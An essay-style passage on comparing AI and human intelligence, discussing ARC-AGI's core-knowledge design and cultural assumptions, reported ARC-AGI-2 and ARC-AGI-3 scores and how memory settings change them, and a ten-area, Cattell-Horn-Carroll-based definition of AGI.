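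A claim about general ability also needs to be checked against tasks unlike the test, and these tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that tests correlate only when their items vary enough in difficulty to spread out the test takers' scores. If every model solves all of these tasks, the lack of a correlation is not evidence either way. People need to take them too, since otherwise we can't tell whether the test score predicts performance on them as well for machines as for people.

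### ARC-AGI and knowledge that everyone has

Raven tried to remove the effects of language and training by using meaningless shapes, and Chollet made a similar attempt for machines. As Vahdati and colleagues explain, Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and initial knowledge. By this definition, skill at a task someone has practised for years is weak evidence of intelligence. A fair comparison also has to control for what the test takers already know.

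The ARC puzzles assume only "core knowledge", a small set of abilities that developmental psychologists believe people have from very early in life. These include a basic grasp of number and geometry, and the understanding that objects persist and that some things act towards goals. Vahdati and colleagues write that this makes the test "culture-fair", the name Cattell gave to his test half a century earlier.

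ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) describes as a test of learning in new environments, also removes the instructions. The player sees a simple game on a grid and has to discover its rules and its goal by acting. Machine scores have risen very quickly:

| Test and date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
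| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, software that keeps its reasoning | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2, December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's competition entry | 91.25% |

The first score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The last score is from hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The previous year's winner had scored 24 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, again with special software.

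If people would do as well on the hidden puzzles as they did on the others, Chen's system scores far above the average person on ARC-AGI-2 but below the panel.

The two September scores were obtained with software that differs in how much the model can remember. The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other version also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. ARC Prize defends the standard software as a way to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. For a comparison with people, the higher score seems more relevant, because the human players could remember their reasoning between moves.

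### Whether core knowledge is free of culture

Atari and colleagues cite research showing that even seemingly basic processes, such as spatial reasoning and the perception of visual illusions, vary between populations. Gonthier gives examples of differences in how people treat mirror images and exact numbers. These are directly relevant to ARC, because many of its puzzles involve reflections or counting.

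The puzzles also require more than the sense of objects and quantity that everyone may be born with. In one that Ahn and colleagues used, the solver must turn every group of connected squares green if it has fewer than three squares. This puzzle combines exact counting with a conditional rule, and shows both through a row of before-and-after diagrams. A person has to know, or guess, that the left grid comes first. The games of ARC-AGI-3 may also be easier for people who have played other video games.

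These are reasons to expect cultural differences, but the samples described here cannot confirm them. The Mechanical Turk group averaged 15 years of education, and 98 percent spoke English as their first language. A better test would be to give ARC puzzles to people with little schooling and measure how much practice with the format raised their scores, as in the experiment suggested earlier for matrices.

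Limiting a test to core knowledge does not make the comparison equal either. A model can practise on huge numbers of similar puzzles, and the winners of the 2025 competition used hundreds of thousands of artificial examples. On Chollet's definition, that practice should count against them, but the percentage of puzzles solved does not reflect it. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer by counting actions. GPT-6 Astra used 52 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline, which is strong evidence that it learns new games efficiently once it starts playing. The count excludes both what the model learned in training and the decades of experience an adult brings to the game.

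ARC Prize does not regard these results as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which many problems outside the games lack.

### A definition of AGI built on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach, including learned knowledge in the test instead of removing it. It defines AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and divides that adult's abilities into ten areas, among them general knowledge, reasoning and memory. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which extends Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence. Each area counts for a tenth of the total score.

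This definition at least specifies which humans machines are compared with. It also makes gaps visible, because a machine that solves hard mathematics but cannot remember what it learned yesterday would score very unevenly across the ten areas. The total score can hide such a gap, however. A machine with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would score 90 percent, but might be useless for any job that needs the missing ability.

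Psychologists arrived at these ten areas by studying which abilities vary together in people, and Hou and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that models' abilities group in the same way. This is a more serious difficulty for the definition, but it does not refute it, because the groups they tested were not the ten areas and the models were not the strongest available.

The ten areas can still serve as a checklist of things an educated adult can do. This use requires no assumption about how abilities are organised in machines, and a gap in any one area is informative by itself. Treating the total as an amount of general intelligence does require an assumption about that organisation, which researchers would have to test on machines.
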